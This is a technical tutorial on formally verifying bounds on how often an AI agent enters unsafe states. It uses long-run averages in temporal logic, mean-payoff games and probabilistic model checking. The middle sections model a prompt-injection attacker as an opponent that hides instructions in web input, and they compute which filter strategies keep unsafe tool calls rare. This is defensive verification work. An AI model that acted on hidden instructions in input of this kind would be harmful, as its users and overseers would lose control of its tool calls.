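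If p is already fixed, the earlier test for a positive cycle is enough. Repeating the test in a binary search over p also finds the worst frequency. Two different cycle means in a graph with n states differ by at least 1/n², so about 40 tests are enough for a million states.

Sometimes the weights aren't settled, for example because nobody has decided how many minor violations equal a severe one. *An Algorithm for Linear Parametric Minimum Cycle Mean Problem* (2026) covers this case by letting the weights depend on a parameter. The worst average is then a piecewise linear function of the parameter, so the designer can see at which values a different cycle becomes the worst.

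### What the frequency leaves out

Suppose we remove the transition from s0 to s2 and put a chain of 1,000 unsafe states in front of the four-state agent to represent a one-time risky migration. The largest cycle mean is then 0, because the only remaining cycle is s0 s1. But if the agent runs for 10,000 steps, 10% of the states it visits are unsafe. Even with a chain of a million unsafe states, the long-run frequency would still be 0.

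A finite burst of unsafe states doesn't change the long-run frequency, but it does increase the slack c needed for the bound to hold. In this example, the smallest sufficient slack for p = 0 is 1,000, the size of the burst. A report on a model should therefore give the slack along with the frequency. For an agent that runs for n steps, the share of unsafe states is at most p + c/n.

### Adding temporal requirements

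A designer may want an agent to keep completing tasks while the frequency of unsafe states stays low. In LTL with long-run averages, this is GF done ∧ LimSupAvg(u) ≤ p. If all runs must satisfy the formula, its two halves can be checked separately. They must be checked together when we look for one run that satisfies both, or when one half is an assumption.

Suppose we require the four-state agent's frequency to be at most 30%, but only on runs with infinitely many safe calls:

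GF(call ∧ ¬u) → LimSupAvg(u) ≤ 3/10.

The assumption rules out the run that repeats s0 s2 s3 forever, which has a frequency of 1/3. But the agent can still make a safe call after 1 pass through the unsafe loop, then after 2 more, 4 more, 8 more and so on. This run has infinitely many safe calls, but its frequency is still 1/3, so the formula fails.

"Infinitely often" is therefore a weak requirement to combine with a frequency. A stronger assumption is that at least one state in ten is a safe call in the long run. Each safe call takes two states, so the run spends at least 20% of its states in the safe loop. That leaves at most 80% for the unsafe loop, so the unsafe frequency is at most 80%/3, or about 26.7%, which is within the 30% bound.

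### Why long-run averages stay decidable

Boker and colleagues compare two ways of adding averages to temporal logic. In the first, a formula can refer to the sum or average up to the current position. In the second, it can refer only to the upper or lower limit of the average over the whole run.

| Logic | What a formula can refer to | Model checking |
|---|---|---|
| CTL with only EX, EF, AX and AG | sums and averages so far | decidable |
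| CTL, LTL or CTL* | sums or averages so far | undecidable |
| LTL | long-run averages | PSPACE-complete |

The first logic can require an agent to be correct at least 95% of the time and never run out of energy, at every point of every run. But when its operators are nested, checking can take at least doubly exponential time, because the problem is equivalent to deciding statements of Presburger arithmetic. Checking becomes undecidable if a formula may compare one ratio of sums with another, because such comparisons can express multiplication.

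The problem in the second row is undecidable even if the only condition allowed on sums is that a sum so far is at least 0, and even if every variable is either true or false. The proof, like the earlier ones, relies on zero tests. Long-run averages can't provide these because changing a single step doesn't change the average.

This also makes the logic in the last row easier to check. The algorithm looks for a run that violates the specification:

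1. It negates the specification. A condition on a long-run average has the same truth value at every position of a run, so the algorithm tries "true" and "false" for each one. Each combination leaves an ordinary LTL formula and a list of conditions on averages.
2. As for ordinary LTL, it runs a Büchi automaton for the formula in step with the model. The run must visit an accepting location infinitely often.
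3. It searches each reachable strongly connected component that contains an accepting location for a run with the right averages, even if that run never visits the location.
4. If it finds one, a suitable violating run also exists. We can insert a detour through the accepting location at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The detours all have the same length and become so rare that the averages stay the same.

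The safe calls in the 30% example are detours of this kind. They satisfied the temporal condition without reducing the frequency.

The running time is polynomial in the number of states and exponential in the length of the formula. We can also put path quantifiers in front of these conditions, because whether a suitable run exists depends only on the state where it starts. For example, AG E(LimSupAvg(u) ≤ 1/20) means that from every reachable state, the agent can continue in a way that keeps the long-run frequency of unsafe states at or below 5%. The four-state agent satisfies this because it can always return to the safe loop.

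### Frequencies of temporal formulas

In the logic of Boker and colleagues, each number belongs to a state of the model. *A Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Constraints* (Tomita, Hiura and colleagues, 2012) also lets the number depend on the future of the run. Its logic, LTL^mp, has a variable 1_φ for each formula φ. The variable equals 1 at positions where φ holds and 0 elsewhere, so its long-run average is the frequency of φ.

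This makes several earlier bounds easier to write. The variable for ¬u ∧ X u counts entries into unsafe stretches, so we don't need an extra label. A penalty of 5 for each entry and 1 for each unsafe state becomes 5·1_(¬u ∧ X u) + 1_u. We can also bound a conditional ratio. To require that fewer than a quarter of the tool calls are unsafe in the long run, we assign 3 to each unsafe call, −1 to each safe call and 0 to every other state, and require the upper limit of the average to be below 0.

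The average must be strictly below 0. If an average of 0 were enough, a run with ever rarer calls would satisfy the condition even if every call was unsafe, because its average would be 0.

Tomita and colleagues find suitable runs by *linear programming*, which optimises a quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns are how often the run uses each transition, as in the certificates for exact counts. The conditions on averages become additional inequalities.

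For example, suppose a safe call completes one task and an unsafe call completes three. The designer wants an average of at least 0.7 tasks per state, with as few unsafe states as possible. If x is the number of passes through the unsafe loop and y the number through the safe loop, the problem is:

- Minimise x, the number of unsafe states.
- Complete enough tasks: 3x + y ≥ 0.7(3x + 2y).
- Fix the total number of states, for example 3x + 2y = 30.

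The solution is x = 4 and y = 9. The agent completes 21 tasks in 30 states, and 4 of these states are unsafe. No run that meets the required task rate has a long-run frequency of unsafe states below 4/30, about 13.3%.

Exact counts required whole numbers and connected transitions. Long-run averages within a strongly connected component require neither, because a run can approximate any fractions and can move between separate cycles so rarely that the moves don't affect the average. Linear programming is therefore enough, and it takes polynomial time, whereas finding whole-number solutions is NP-hard in general.

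The method can also check whether a specification contradicts itself. For example, a specification might require that at most 5% of states are unsafe in the long run, and also that any ten consecutive states include at least one payment. Since a payment counts as an unsafe state, the second requirement makes at least 10% of states unsafe, so no agent can satisfy both. An algorithm can find every such contradiction in LTL^mp specifications in exponential time, but no algorithm can do this for CCTL with subtraction.

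*Verification and Optimization Methods for Mean-Payoff Temporal Logic* (Tomita, Hagihara and Yonezaki, 2014) develops further algorithms for the logic. The logic is decidable because all its averages cover the whole future of a run. The undecidable logic of Bouyer and colleagues also allows averages that end when an event occurs.

### Discounted counts

Discounting gives the most weight to the beginning of a run, which doesn't count toward the long-run frequency. If an unsafe state after i steps has weight 0.99^i, the first 69 steps have half the total weight.

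| Run | Long-run frequency | Discounted count |
|---|---|---|
| s0 s2 s3 repeated forever | 1/3 | 33.3 |
| 100 unsafe states, then none | 0 | 63.4 |
| 1,000 safe states, then only unsafe ones | 1 | 0.004 |

The last run is unsafe forever after its first 1,000 steps, but its discounted count is close to zero. A designer who uses discounting should therefore choose the factor to match how long the agent will run. A factor of 0.9999 instead of 0.99 puts half of the weight on roughly the first 6,900 steps.

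A program can find the worst discounted count in polynomial time. Let V(s) be the worst count from state s, which equals the state's own weight plus 0.99 times the largest V among its successors. For the four-state agent, this gives 33.3 at s0, 33.7 at s2, and 33.0 at s1 and s3. Multiplying the value at s0 by 1 − 0.99 gives about 0.333, close to the worst long-run frequency. On a finite model, the two get closer as the discount factor approaches 1.

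In the discounted LTL of Almagor and colleagues, F_η u has the value η(i) if the first unsafe state comes after i steps, where η is a function that decreases towards 0. With η(i) = (1/2)^i, the formula G(u → X ¬F_η u) grades the shortest gap between unsafe states:

| Shortest gap on the run | Value of the formula |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 0 |
| 2 steps | 1/2 |
| 3 steps | 3/4 |
| 4 steps | 7/8 |

The four-state agent gets 3/4, the value of its worst run. Requiring at least 3/4 is therefore the same as requiring gap 3. A run with a single gap of three steps gets the same value as a run on which every gap is that short, so the formula doesn't measure frequency.

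The formula can take infinitely many values, but a finite automaton is enough to check it against a threshold. For a threshold of 3/4, the automaton only has to store the last two steps, because a later unsafe state can't lower the value below 3/4. A threshold closer to 1 or a slower discount requires a longer memory.

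## Agents facing an environment or other agents

The checks so far treat all transitions alike, whether the agent or someone else decides them. But when an agent reads a web page, the page's author can influence what the agent does next. A designer usually wants to know whether the agent can stay within the bound whatever others do. The path quantifier A is too strict for this because it also covers runs on which the agent makes bad choices it could avoid. E is too weak because it requires only one run, which may depend on an attacker's cooperation.

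### The example agent under attack

Suppose the four-state agent reads outside input before each tool call, and an attacker can hide instructions in that input. Hostile input leads to an unsafe call. During the review that follows, staff add the attack to a filter. If the agent switches the filter on for its next call, that call is safe. By the call after that, the attacker has found an attack that the filter misses.

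| State | What happens | Label | Who decides | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | the agent plans | plan | attacker | s1 or s2 |
| s1 | safe tool call | none | nobody | s0 |
| s2 | unsafe tool call | u | nobody | s3 |
| s3 | review | review | nobody | s4 |
| s4 | the agent plans with an updated filter | plan | agent, then attacker | s1 with the filter; s1 or s2 without it |

On the worst run, the agent never uses the filter and the attacker always attacks. This run repeats s2 s3 s4, so its unsafe frequency is 1/3. On the best run, the attacker never attacks, and the frequency is 0. Checking the bound with A gives 1/3 and checking it with E gives 0, but neither is the lowest frequency that the agent can guarantee.

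### Strategies instead of path quantifiers

A *strategy* is a rule that picks an agent's next action from the history so far. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced, replaces A and E with the *strategic modality* ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, where C is a set of agents called a coalition. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G ¬u means that the members of C have strategies that keep the run free of unsafe states, whatever the other agents do.

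⟨⟨C⟩⟩ means the same as A when C is empty, because nobody's choices are fixed, and the same as E when C contains all the agents, because their strategies determine a single run. In ATL, as in CTL, each temporal operator must come directly after a modality, but ATL* drops this rule.

The models are *concurrent game structures*. In each state, all agents choose their actions at the same time, and the combination of actions determines the next state. An agent with no influence in a state has only one action there.

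To check ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩G ¬u, the algorithm starts with all safe states. It removes a state if, for each of the agent's actions, the others have a reply that leads out of the remaining set, repeating this until nothing changes. In the example, it removes s0 first, because the attacker can move from there to s2. It then removes s1, because s1 leads only to s0. Next it removes s4, and finally s3. No state remains, so the agent can't guarantee "never unsafe" from any state.

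The same algorithm can check a gap bound if we add a counter to the model for the steps since the last unsafe state. The gap guaranteed across all runs is 3, because a run may repeat s2 s3 s4. But an agent that always uses the filter passes through s3, s4, s1 and s0 before the next unsafe call, so it can enforce a gap of 5.

Model checking is P-complete for ATL and 2EXPTIME-complete for ATL*, according to a comparison by Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025), in *ATL\*AS*.

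### The lowest frequency the agent can enforce

In a *mean-payoff game*, two players, Max and Min, forever move a token along the edges of a graph. Each edge has a number. Max tries to maximize the long-run average of these numbers, and Min tries to minimize it. In our example, the agent is Max, the attacker is Min, and every edge out of an unsafe state has the number −1, while all other edges have 0.

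In such a game, each player has an optimal strategy that needs no memory, so it depends only on the current state. We can therefore fix one player's choice in each state and look at the loops that the other player can still reach:

| Fixed strategy | Remaining loops | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| The agent always uses the filter | s0 s1, and s0 s2 s3 s4 s1 | frequency at most 1/5 |
| The attacker always attacks | s0 s2 s3 s4 s1, and s2 s3 s4 | frequency at least 1/5 |

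The best enforceable frequency is therefore exactly 1/5.

Each row of the table is a certificate that Karp's algorithm can check in polynomial time. The agent's strategy proves that 1/5 is enforceable, and the attacker's strategy proves that nothing lower is. The problem is in NP because its "yes" answers have short certificates, and in coNP because its "no" answers do too. Finding the strategies is harder than checking them. An agent with two options in each of 100 states has 2^100 memoryless strategies.

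*A symmetric recursive algorithm for mean-payoff games* (Ohlmann, 2026) stated in March 2026 that no deterministic algorithm faster than exponential was known for these games. In October, OpenAI published one that runs in *quasipolynomial* time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) also obtained a quasipolynomial bound, using a more general method that encloses the values of all the states in a box and shrinks each side by an eighth per round.

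It is still unknown whether mean-payoff games can be solved in polynomial time. A designer needs the strategy as well as the value, and *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (2026) shows that knowing the values doesn't make the strategy easier to find.

For bounds on unsafe states, these worst cases matter less than they seem to. An older algorithm by Zwick and Paterson takes time polynomial in the size of the graph and its largest number, which is small here. For a bound of 5%, it is 19, as in the balance for a prefix ratio. *Strategy iteration* is also fast in practice. It starts with any strategy, computes the opponent's best reply, improves the choices that this reply exploits, and repeats. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) proves that a variant takes polynomial time on average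 after small random changes to the numbers in any game, which helps explain this speed.

### One strategy for the task and the bound

An agent that must keep a bound usually also has a task, so Najib adds a condition on averages to ATL*'s modality. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩_[mp ≥ q] ψ means that coalition C has a strategy that guarantees both the temporal formula ψ and a long-run average payoff (limit inferior) of at least q. If unsafe states have payoff −1 and all others have payoff 0, mp ≥ −1/20 means that the long-run frequency of unsafe states is at most 5%.

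The strategy has to achieve both at once. Checking the two halves separately, which is enough for a specification that begins with A, no longer works with strategies, as Najib shows with a three-state game. One agent chooses once between two states, u and v, and then stays there forever:

- In u, the label p always holds, but each step pays 0.
- In v, each step pays 1, but p doesn't hold.

The agent can guarantee G p by choosing u, and it can guarantee an average of 1 by choosing v. It can't guarantee both, even though it has no opponent. If we subtract 1 from every payoff, the game becomes a choice between working unsafely forever and staying safe but idle forever. Checking the two goals separately would show that the agent can do its task and that it can stay safe, but would miss the conflict between them.

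A condition can combine bounds on several averages with "and" but not with "or". Najib leaves out "or" because it would let the agent meet one bound against some opponents and another bound against others, which is weaker than guaranteeing either one.

### From the formula to a game

To check such a formula, Najib's algorithm works from the innermost modality outwards:

1. It replaces each inner formula that it has already evaluated with a new label on the states where that formula holds.
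2. It translates the temporal part into a *deterministic parity automaton*. This automaton gives each of its locations a number, and it accepts a run if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even.
3. It splits each step in two, so that the coalition moves first and everyone else replies. It then runs the automaton in step with this game.
4. It solves the result, a *mean-payoff parity game*, in which the coalition must satisfy the automaton and keep the average high enough.
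5. It labels the states from which the coalition wins.

The automaton for "infinitely many tool calls" has two locations, numbered 0 and 1. It is in location 0 after a tool call and in location 1 after any other state, so it accepts exactly when tool calls recur forever.

In ordinary LTL model checking, the automaton can be nondeterministic and guess how the run will continue. Here the attacker controls the continuation and could make any guess wrong, so the automaton must be deterministic.

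The split in step 3 inserts an intermediate state into each step, so a naive check of X ¬u would test the intermediate state instead of the next real one. The formula for gap 3 uses X, so it would then cover one step instead of two. Najib avoids this by moving the automaton once per full round.

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdziński (2005), in *Mean-Payoff Parity Games*, studied these games for systems with both fairness assumptions and limits on resources.

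### What the check costs

| What the formula contains | One bound on an average | Several bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds only, strategies without memory | in NP and coNP | NP-complete |
| Bounds only, strategies with memory | in NP and coNP | coNP-complete |
| Bounds and ATL operators, no nested modalities | in NP and coNP | polynomial time if the number of bounds is fixed and the numbers are small* |
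| Full logic, strategies without memory | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Full logic, finite memory | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Full logic, unlimited memory | 2EXPTIME-complete | open |

\* For strategies with finite memory.

With one bound, checking the full logic is in the same complexity class as checking ATL* without any bound. The complexity is high because the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the temporal formula. Many specifications avoid this because they belong to a fragment called GR(1), whose formulas have the form "if these events keep happening, then those events keep happening", such as "if users keep sending requests and staff keep finishing reviews, the agent keeps completing tasks". With m assumptions and k guarantees, the automaton needs only about m times k locations, and with one bound the check is again in NP and coNP if no modalities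 are nested.

Najib published these results in August 2026, and the October algorithms improve on some of them. The algorithm in *A pseudo-quasi-polynomial algorithm for solving mean-payoff parity games* (Daviaud, Jurdzinski and Lazic, 2018) ran in quasipolynomial time only if the payoffs were small. Soleymani and Farina report that OpenAI has removed this restriction. A GR(1) specification with one bound can therefore now be checked in quasipolynomial time.

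### How much the strategy must remember

Suppose the agent in the example can also choose at s0 to work offline, which takes it to a safe state, s5, and then back to s0. It can enforce an unsafe frequency of 0 by always working offline. But if it must also make infinitely many tool calls, it has to keep returning to outside input, and the attacker can force one unsafe state each time.

Without memory, the agent makes the same choice every time it reaches s0. If it always works offline, it fails the task, and if it never does, the frequency is 1/5. With a counter, it can work offline for a number of rounds before each return:

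| Offline rounds before each return | Unsafe frequency under constant attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/5 |
| 8 | 1/21, about 4.8% |
| 48 | 1/101, just under 1% |
| 498 | 1/1,001, just under 0.1% |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on | 0 |

The last strategy needs infinite memory, because its offline phases grow without limit. No strategy with finite memory can reduce the long-run frequency of unsafe states to 0, because under constant attack it eventually repeats a fixed cycle, which must contain a tool call and therefore an unsafe state.

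Najib proves that this pattern holds in general for one bound. Finite memory is enough to achieve any value short of the best one, and only the best value may require infinite memory. The number of memory states grows in proportion to the bound's denominator. In Najib's two-state example, a threshold of 1 − 1/b requires at least b/2 memory states.

This makes the number of memory states exponential in the number of digits of the bound. A bound of one in a million may require about 500,000 states, but a 19-bit counter can track them.

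Infinite memory would be of little use even if an agent had it. The strategy in the last row satisfies "infinitely many tool calls" while the agent gradually stops working. A better specification sets a minimum rate for the task, which means bounding a second average. Suppose the agent must make a tool call in at least 10% of states. The attacker can make at least half of these calls unsafe, since only the call after a review is protected. The lowest unsafe frequency the agent can guarantee is therefore 5%, which it can reach by adjusting the length of each offline phase to what the attacker has just done.

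Najib's example with two averages is a warehouse. Two robots can move a pallet only if both choose the same loading bay, and other traffic can block the aisle before each delivery. Each delivery adds 4 to the total of the production line it serves, and each blockage subtracts 1 from both lines' totals. By alternating between the bays, the robots can guarantee each line an average of 1/3 per step, because even if traffic blocks the aisle before every delivery, a full cycle takes six steps and adds 4 − 2 = 2 to each total. No memoryless strategy guarantees that both lines keep receiving deliveries, but one bit of memory, recording the last bay served, is enough.

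Nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide if a suitable strategy exists when an agent with unlimited memory must satisfy both bounds on several averages and a temporal requirement. This matters little in practice, because software has finite memory.

### Limits on running totals

In an *energy game*, a player must keep a credit like the one for ratio bounds from falling below zero, whatever the opponent does. The initial credit acts as slack. For p = 1/5, where a safe state adds 1 and an unsafe one subtracts 4, the agent that always uses the filter needs an initial credit of 3:

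| State | s0 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s1 | s0 | s2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

A strategy with finite memory keeps the long-run frequency of unsafe states at or below p exactly when some finite initial credit is enough for it. This is because fixing the strategy leaves a finite graph, and both conditions depend on the worst cycle in that graph. With infinite memory, the equivalence can fail. The agent whose offline phases keep doubling has a frequency of 0, but it enters unsafe states infinitely often, so no finite credit is enough if p is 0.

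Resource-bounded versions of ATL give a coalition a fixed budget for the whole run. If each unsafe state uses one unit, a budget of k limits the run to at most k unsafe states. The agent with the offline option can stay within any budget of at least 1 by working offline once the budget is used up, but then it no longer makes infinitely many tool calls. Checking these logics also takes more bookkeeping than checking Najib's, because whether a formula holds in a state depends on how much of the budget is left.

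Bulling and Goranko let the available actions depend on the payoffs so far. The token bucket from the section on ratio bounds is a rule of this kind.

Robust ATL*, by Murano, Neider and Zimmermann, grades how well a coalition can satisfy a formula, much as robust CTL does for path quantifiers. Its model checking is also 2EXPTIME-complete, and its grades don't measure frequency either.

### What current tools can check

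MCMAS is a model checker for ATL. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli built ATL\*AS, a C++ program that checks full ATL\* by translating formulas into parity games. It stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams, a compressed format that often makes large models manageable. They tested it on artificial benchmarks and on a cybersecurity scenario with an attacker and several defenders. ATL\*AS can also treat runs as finite, which suits agents whose sessions end, and they found this mode considerably faster.

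The logic that ATL\*AS checks has no payoffs, so a formula can't refer directly to a long-run frequency. Count, gap and window bounds need only counters in the model. Adding a token bucket to the model lets a formula bound frequencies too. For p = 1/5, the bucket holds at most four tokens, gains one in each safe state and loses four in each unsafe one. If the bucket starts full, an agent that always uses the filter never overdraws it. The formula ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩G ¬overdrawn therefore holds, which implies that the frequency of unsafe states is at most 1/5. Failure with one bucket size doesn't refute the frequency bound, because a larger bucket might still work.

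A positive verdict shows that a suitable strategy exists, but the language model may not follow it, so the framework has to enforce it, here by switching the filter on after every review. Once the strategy is enforced, the agent has no choices left in the formal model, so an ordinary check with A covers everything the attacker can do.

When many strategies would work, the framework can allow more than one. In *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games*, Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011) look for the strategy that blocks the fewest transitions on average while guaranteeing a temporal requirement. They translate this into a mean-payoff parity game and show that the problem is in NP and coNP.

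Najib's method assumes that all agents know the current state, but a real agent can't see whether a web page contains hostile instructions. The assumption is harmless in the example, because the agent only has to know that a review has just ended. If the model recorded the attack in a state before the agent's choice, the check could return a strategy of reading only clean pages, which no real agent can follow.

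The method also assumes that agents don't choose at random. Suppose the agent reads one of two pages in each round while the attacker poisons one of them. If the agent follows a fixed rule, some attacker can poison the page it reads in every round, so the check would report that the agent can't avoid any attacks. An agent that chose by tossing a coin would avoid half of them on average.

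## Agents that behave at random

An agent that tosses a coin to choose a page could still pick the poisoned one every time. Picking it forever has probability 0, but a check of all runs includes that run anyway, so the coin doesn't improve the result. To account for probabilities, we need a Markov chain, or a Markov decision process if a controller also makes choices.

### Bad runs and bad states

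For such agents, "unsafe 5% of the time" can mean that 5% of runs contain an unsafe state, or that 5% of the states within a run are unsafe. In the random version of the four-state agent, each round of planning leads to an unsafe call with probability 0.1, and the two quantities are far apart:

- The probability of at least one unsafe call in ten rounds is 1 − 0.9^10, about 65%.
- An average round has 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1 states, of which 0.1 are unsafe. The long-run frequency of unsafe states is therefore 0.1/2.1 = 1/21, about 4.8%.

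With more rounds, the first number approaches 100%, while the second stays the same.

A 5% bound on the long-run frequency of unsafe states fails on the run that repeats s0 s2 s3, where that frequency is 1/3. But the agent follows this run for m rounds with probability 0.1^m, which tends to 0 as m grows. By the law of large numbers, the share of rounds with an unsafe call converges to 10% with probability 1, so the frequency of unsafe states converges to 1/21, or about 4.8%. Infinitely many runs behave differently, but their combined probability is 0, so the 5% bound holds with probability 1. It would fail if the chance of an unsafe call rose only slightly, from 10% to 10.6%.

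If every run of a finite model has a long-run unsafe frequency of at most p, then every stretch of every run meets the ratio bound with some fixed slack. This guarantee fails when the frequency bound holds only with probability 1. Three unsafe calls in a row occur after about 1,110 rounds on average. With probability 1, an infinite run contains bursts of every length, so some burst eventually exceeds any slack the designer allows.

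A ratio counted only from the start of the run is easier to keep. For p = 5%, a safe round lowers the balance by 2 and an unsafe one raises it by 17, so the balance falls by 0.1 per round on average. Lundberg's inequality, which insurers use to estimate the risk of ruin, shows that with a slack of 26 at least 95% of runs never break the bound.

### What PCTL can express

PCTL, the logic that ProbGuard uses, can express limits on the probability of bad runs. Hansson and Jonsson published it in 1994. In the syntax that Chodil and Kučera give in *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic* (2025), P≥0.9(Φ) means that a run from the current state satisfies Φ with probability at least 0.9. Φ can be X f, f U g, or f U^k g. The last requires g to hold within k steps. F and G are the usual abbreviations.

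| PCTL formula | Meaning | At s0 |
|---|---|---|
| P≤0.7(F^19 u) | the chance of an unsafe state within 19 steps is at most 70% | holds (65%) |
| P=1(F u) | an unsafe state occurs with probability 1 | holds |
| P=1(G(u → P=1(X(¬u ∧ P=1(X ¬u))))) | gap 3, with probability 1 | holds |
| P=1(G P≤0.1(X u)) | at every point, the next state is unsafe with a chance of at most 10% | holds |

The first formula uses 19 steps because a round with a safe call takes two steps, so the tenth call comes at step 19 if the first nine are safe. The second shows how P=1 differs from A, because AF u fails at s0 even though the only run that violates it has probability 0.

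PCTL can't limit the share of unsafe states within a run. Tomita, Hagihara and Yonezaki (2011), in *A Probabilistic Temporal Logic with Frequency Operators and Its Model Checking*, give "more than 80% of time points" as an example of what PCTL can't express. The last formula in the table is a partial substitute, because if the chance of an unsafe next state never exceeds 10%, the long-run frequency of unsafe states is at most 10% with probability 1. The same formula with a 5% bound fails because the chance at s0 is 10%, even though the long-run frequency is only 4.8%.

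Checking PCTL on a Markov chain works like the labelling algorithm for CTL, except that the program also computes a probability for each state. If the formula sets a limit of k steps, the program updates these probabilities k times. If there is no limit, it solves a system of linear equations. The running time is linear in the length of the formula and in the step limit, and polynomial in the number of states.

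No algorithm can decide satisfiability for PCTL, that is, whether a formula has a model, even if the formula's only temporal operators are F and G. Chodil and Kučera proved this in 2025, after the problem had been open for more than 30 years, by encoding the counters of a two-counter machine as pairs of probabilities. No tool can therefore find every contradiction in PCTL specifications. The result doesn't affect model checking, where the Markov chain is already given.

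### Finding the frequency on a Markov chain

A *closed class* is a set of states that can all reach one another and that the agent can never leave. On a finite Markov chain, every run enters a closed class with probability 1 and then visits each of its states infinitely often. The program finds the long-run frequency as follows:

1. Split the graph into strongly connected components and keep those that no transition leaves. These are the closed classes.
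2. For each closed class, find the *stationary distribution*, which gives the share of time that a run spends in each state. The share of a state is the sum, over its predecessors, of the predecessor's share times the probability of the transition. Together with the condition that all shares add up to 1, these equations have exactly one solution.
3. Add up the shares of the unsafe states in each class.
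4. Compute the probability of entering each class from the start, again with linear equations.

The four-state agent is a single closed class. If s0 has share x, then s1 has share 0.9x, and s2 and s3 each have share 0.1x. These add up to 2.1x, which must equal 1, so x is 10/21 and the share of s2 is 1/21. The ergodic theorem implies that these shares are also the frequencies along a single run, and *Optimizing Local Satisfaction of Long-Run Average Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses it for the same purpose.

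On a finite Markov chain, the share of steps that a run spends in unsafe states converges with probability 1, so it doesn't matter whether the bound is placed on the upper or the lower limit.

### How an average can hide a bad run

Continuous Stochastic Logic (CSL), a relative of PCTL for continuous time, has a *steady-state operator* S, which some versions of PCTL also include. S≤0.05(u) means the long-run probability of being in an unsafe state is at most 5%. To compute this probability, the program multiplies the unsafe share of each closed class by the chance of entering that class and adds up the results.

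Suppose a new start-up step leads with probability 0.96 to a version of the agent that makes only safe calls, and with probability 0.04 to an unsafe state that the agent never leaves. The average is 0.96 × 0 + 0.04 × 1 = 4%, so S≤0.05(u) holds even though one run in 25 is unsafe forever after start-up.

The average long-run frequency of unsafe states may not match the frequency in any single run. *Accurately Computing Expected Visiting Times and Stationary Distributions in Markov Chains* (2024) gives an example in which a run enters one of two closed classes with probability 1/2 each. In the first class, the run spends 5/8 of its time in one state and 3/8 in another. The second class has only one state. The stationary probabilities of the three states are therefore 5/16, 3/16 and 1/2. If only the state in the second class were unsafe, the average frequency would be 50%, but each run would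 have a long-run frequency of either 0% or 100%.

To find the fraction of runs that meet a bound p, the program should first compare each closed class's unsafe share with p, then add up the probabilities of entering the classes that pass. In the start-up example, this gives 96% for a bound of 5%. With a single closed class, both methods give the same verdict.

### A frequency operator for PCTL

Probabilistic frequency temporal logic (PFTL), introduced by Tomita and colleagues, can express both percentages in one formula. Its operator Q bounds the share of positions on a run where a condition holds, and P bounds the probability of runs that meet the Q bound. P≥0.99(Q≤0.05 u) means that with probability at least 99%, the long-run frequency of unsafe states is at most 5%. The random agent satisfies this formula, but the agent with the start-up step doesn't.

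Q can also cover a finite interval. For example, Q≤0.1 u over positions 0 to 9 means that at most one of the first ten states is unsafe. The random agent satisfies this with probability 0.9477, made up of 0.5905 for no unsafe state and 0.3572 for exactly one.

Short intervals matter because a bound that holds in the long run can still fail on many runs of realistic length. For the random agent, the chance that more than 5% of the states so far are unsafe depends on the number of completed rounds:

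| Rounds | Chance of an unsafe share above 5% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 28% |
| 10,000 | 4% |
| 100,000 | below one in ten million |

A designer whose agent runs for 1,000 rounds should bound the share of those rounds the agent spends in unsafe states, and state the probability that the bound holds, instead of bounding the long-run frequency.

For a finite interval, the algorithm computes the probability of every possible number of unsafe states, extending the interval one position at a time. Its running time grows with the square of the number of states and the cube of the interval's length. For an infinite interval, the algorithm uses the closed classes, and its main step takes time cubic in the number of states.

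Q can also express conditional ratios. Q≤0.1⟨u | call⟩ means that at most 10% of the tool calls are unsafe. The random agent satisfies this with probability 1 in the long run, although the ratio on its worst run is 100%. If an agent enters a closed class that contains no calls, it makes only finitely many calls on that run, so the ratio depends on what happened before entry. The algorithm then has to count calls and unsafe calls up to that point. The number of steps before entry has no fixed limit, so the algorithm stops when the remaining probability is small enough.

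These exact algorithms work only when each P encloses a single X, U or Q, as in CTL. For formulas that nest the operators within a finite interval, Tomita and colleagues simulate runs of the model and apply a *sequential probability ratio test*. After each run, the test compares how well two hypotheses explain the results and stops when one is sufficiently more likely.

Suppose we want to know whether the probability of at most one unsafe state in the first ten is above 92% or below 88%, with an error rate of 5% either way. The test stops after 67 runs if all of them meet the bound. The true probability is 94.77%, for which the test takes about 140 runs on average. The test also works on models with infinitely many states, because it only simulates finite prefixes.

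### Frequencies of temporal formulas on Markov chains

*On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt and Krčál, 2015) adds an operator G^p to LTL. G^p f holds on a run if the fraction of positions where f is true, taken over longer and longer prefixes of the run, has a lower limit of at least p. The 5% bound is therefore G^0.95 ¬u. This logic is also called frequency LTL, but it lacks the frequency until operator of the fLTL discussed earlier, a logic that is undecidable even without probabilities.

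The formula f can refer to the future. Let f be "this state and the next three are all safe", which in LTL is ¬u ∧ X ¬u ∧ XX ¬u ∧ XXX ¬u. To check G^0.8 f on the random agent, the algorithm first computes the probability of f from each state and then weights it by the state's share:

| State | Share of time | Probability of f | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 10/21 | 0.81 | 8.1/21 |
| s1 | 9/21 | 0.9 | 8.1/21 |
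| s2 | 1/21 | 0 | 0 |
| s3 | 1/21 | 0.9 | 0.9/21 |

The products add up to 17.1/21, about 81.4%. G^0.8 f therefore holds with probability 1, while G^0.9 f fails with probability 1.

In general, the algorithm starts with an innermost G^p f and does this calculation for every closed class. It puts a new label on the states of the classes that reach p, and replaces G^p f with "F label". It repeats this until no G^p remains, leaving an ordinary LTL formula that existing methods can check.

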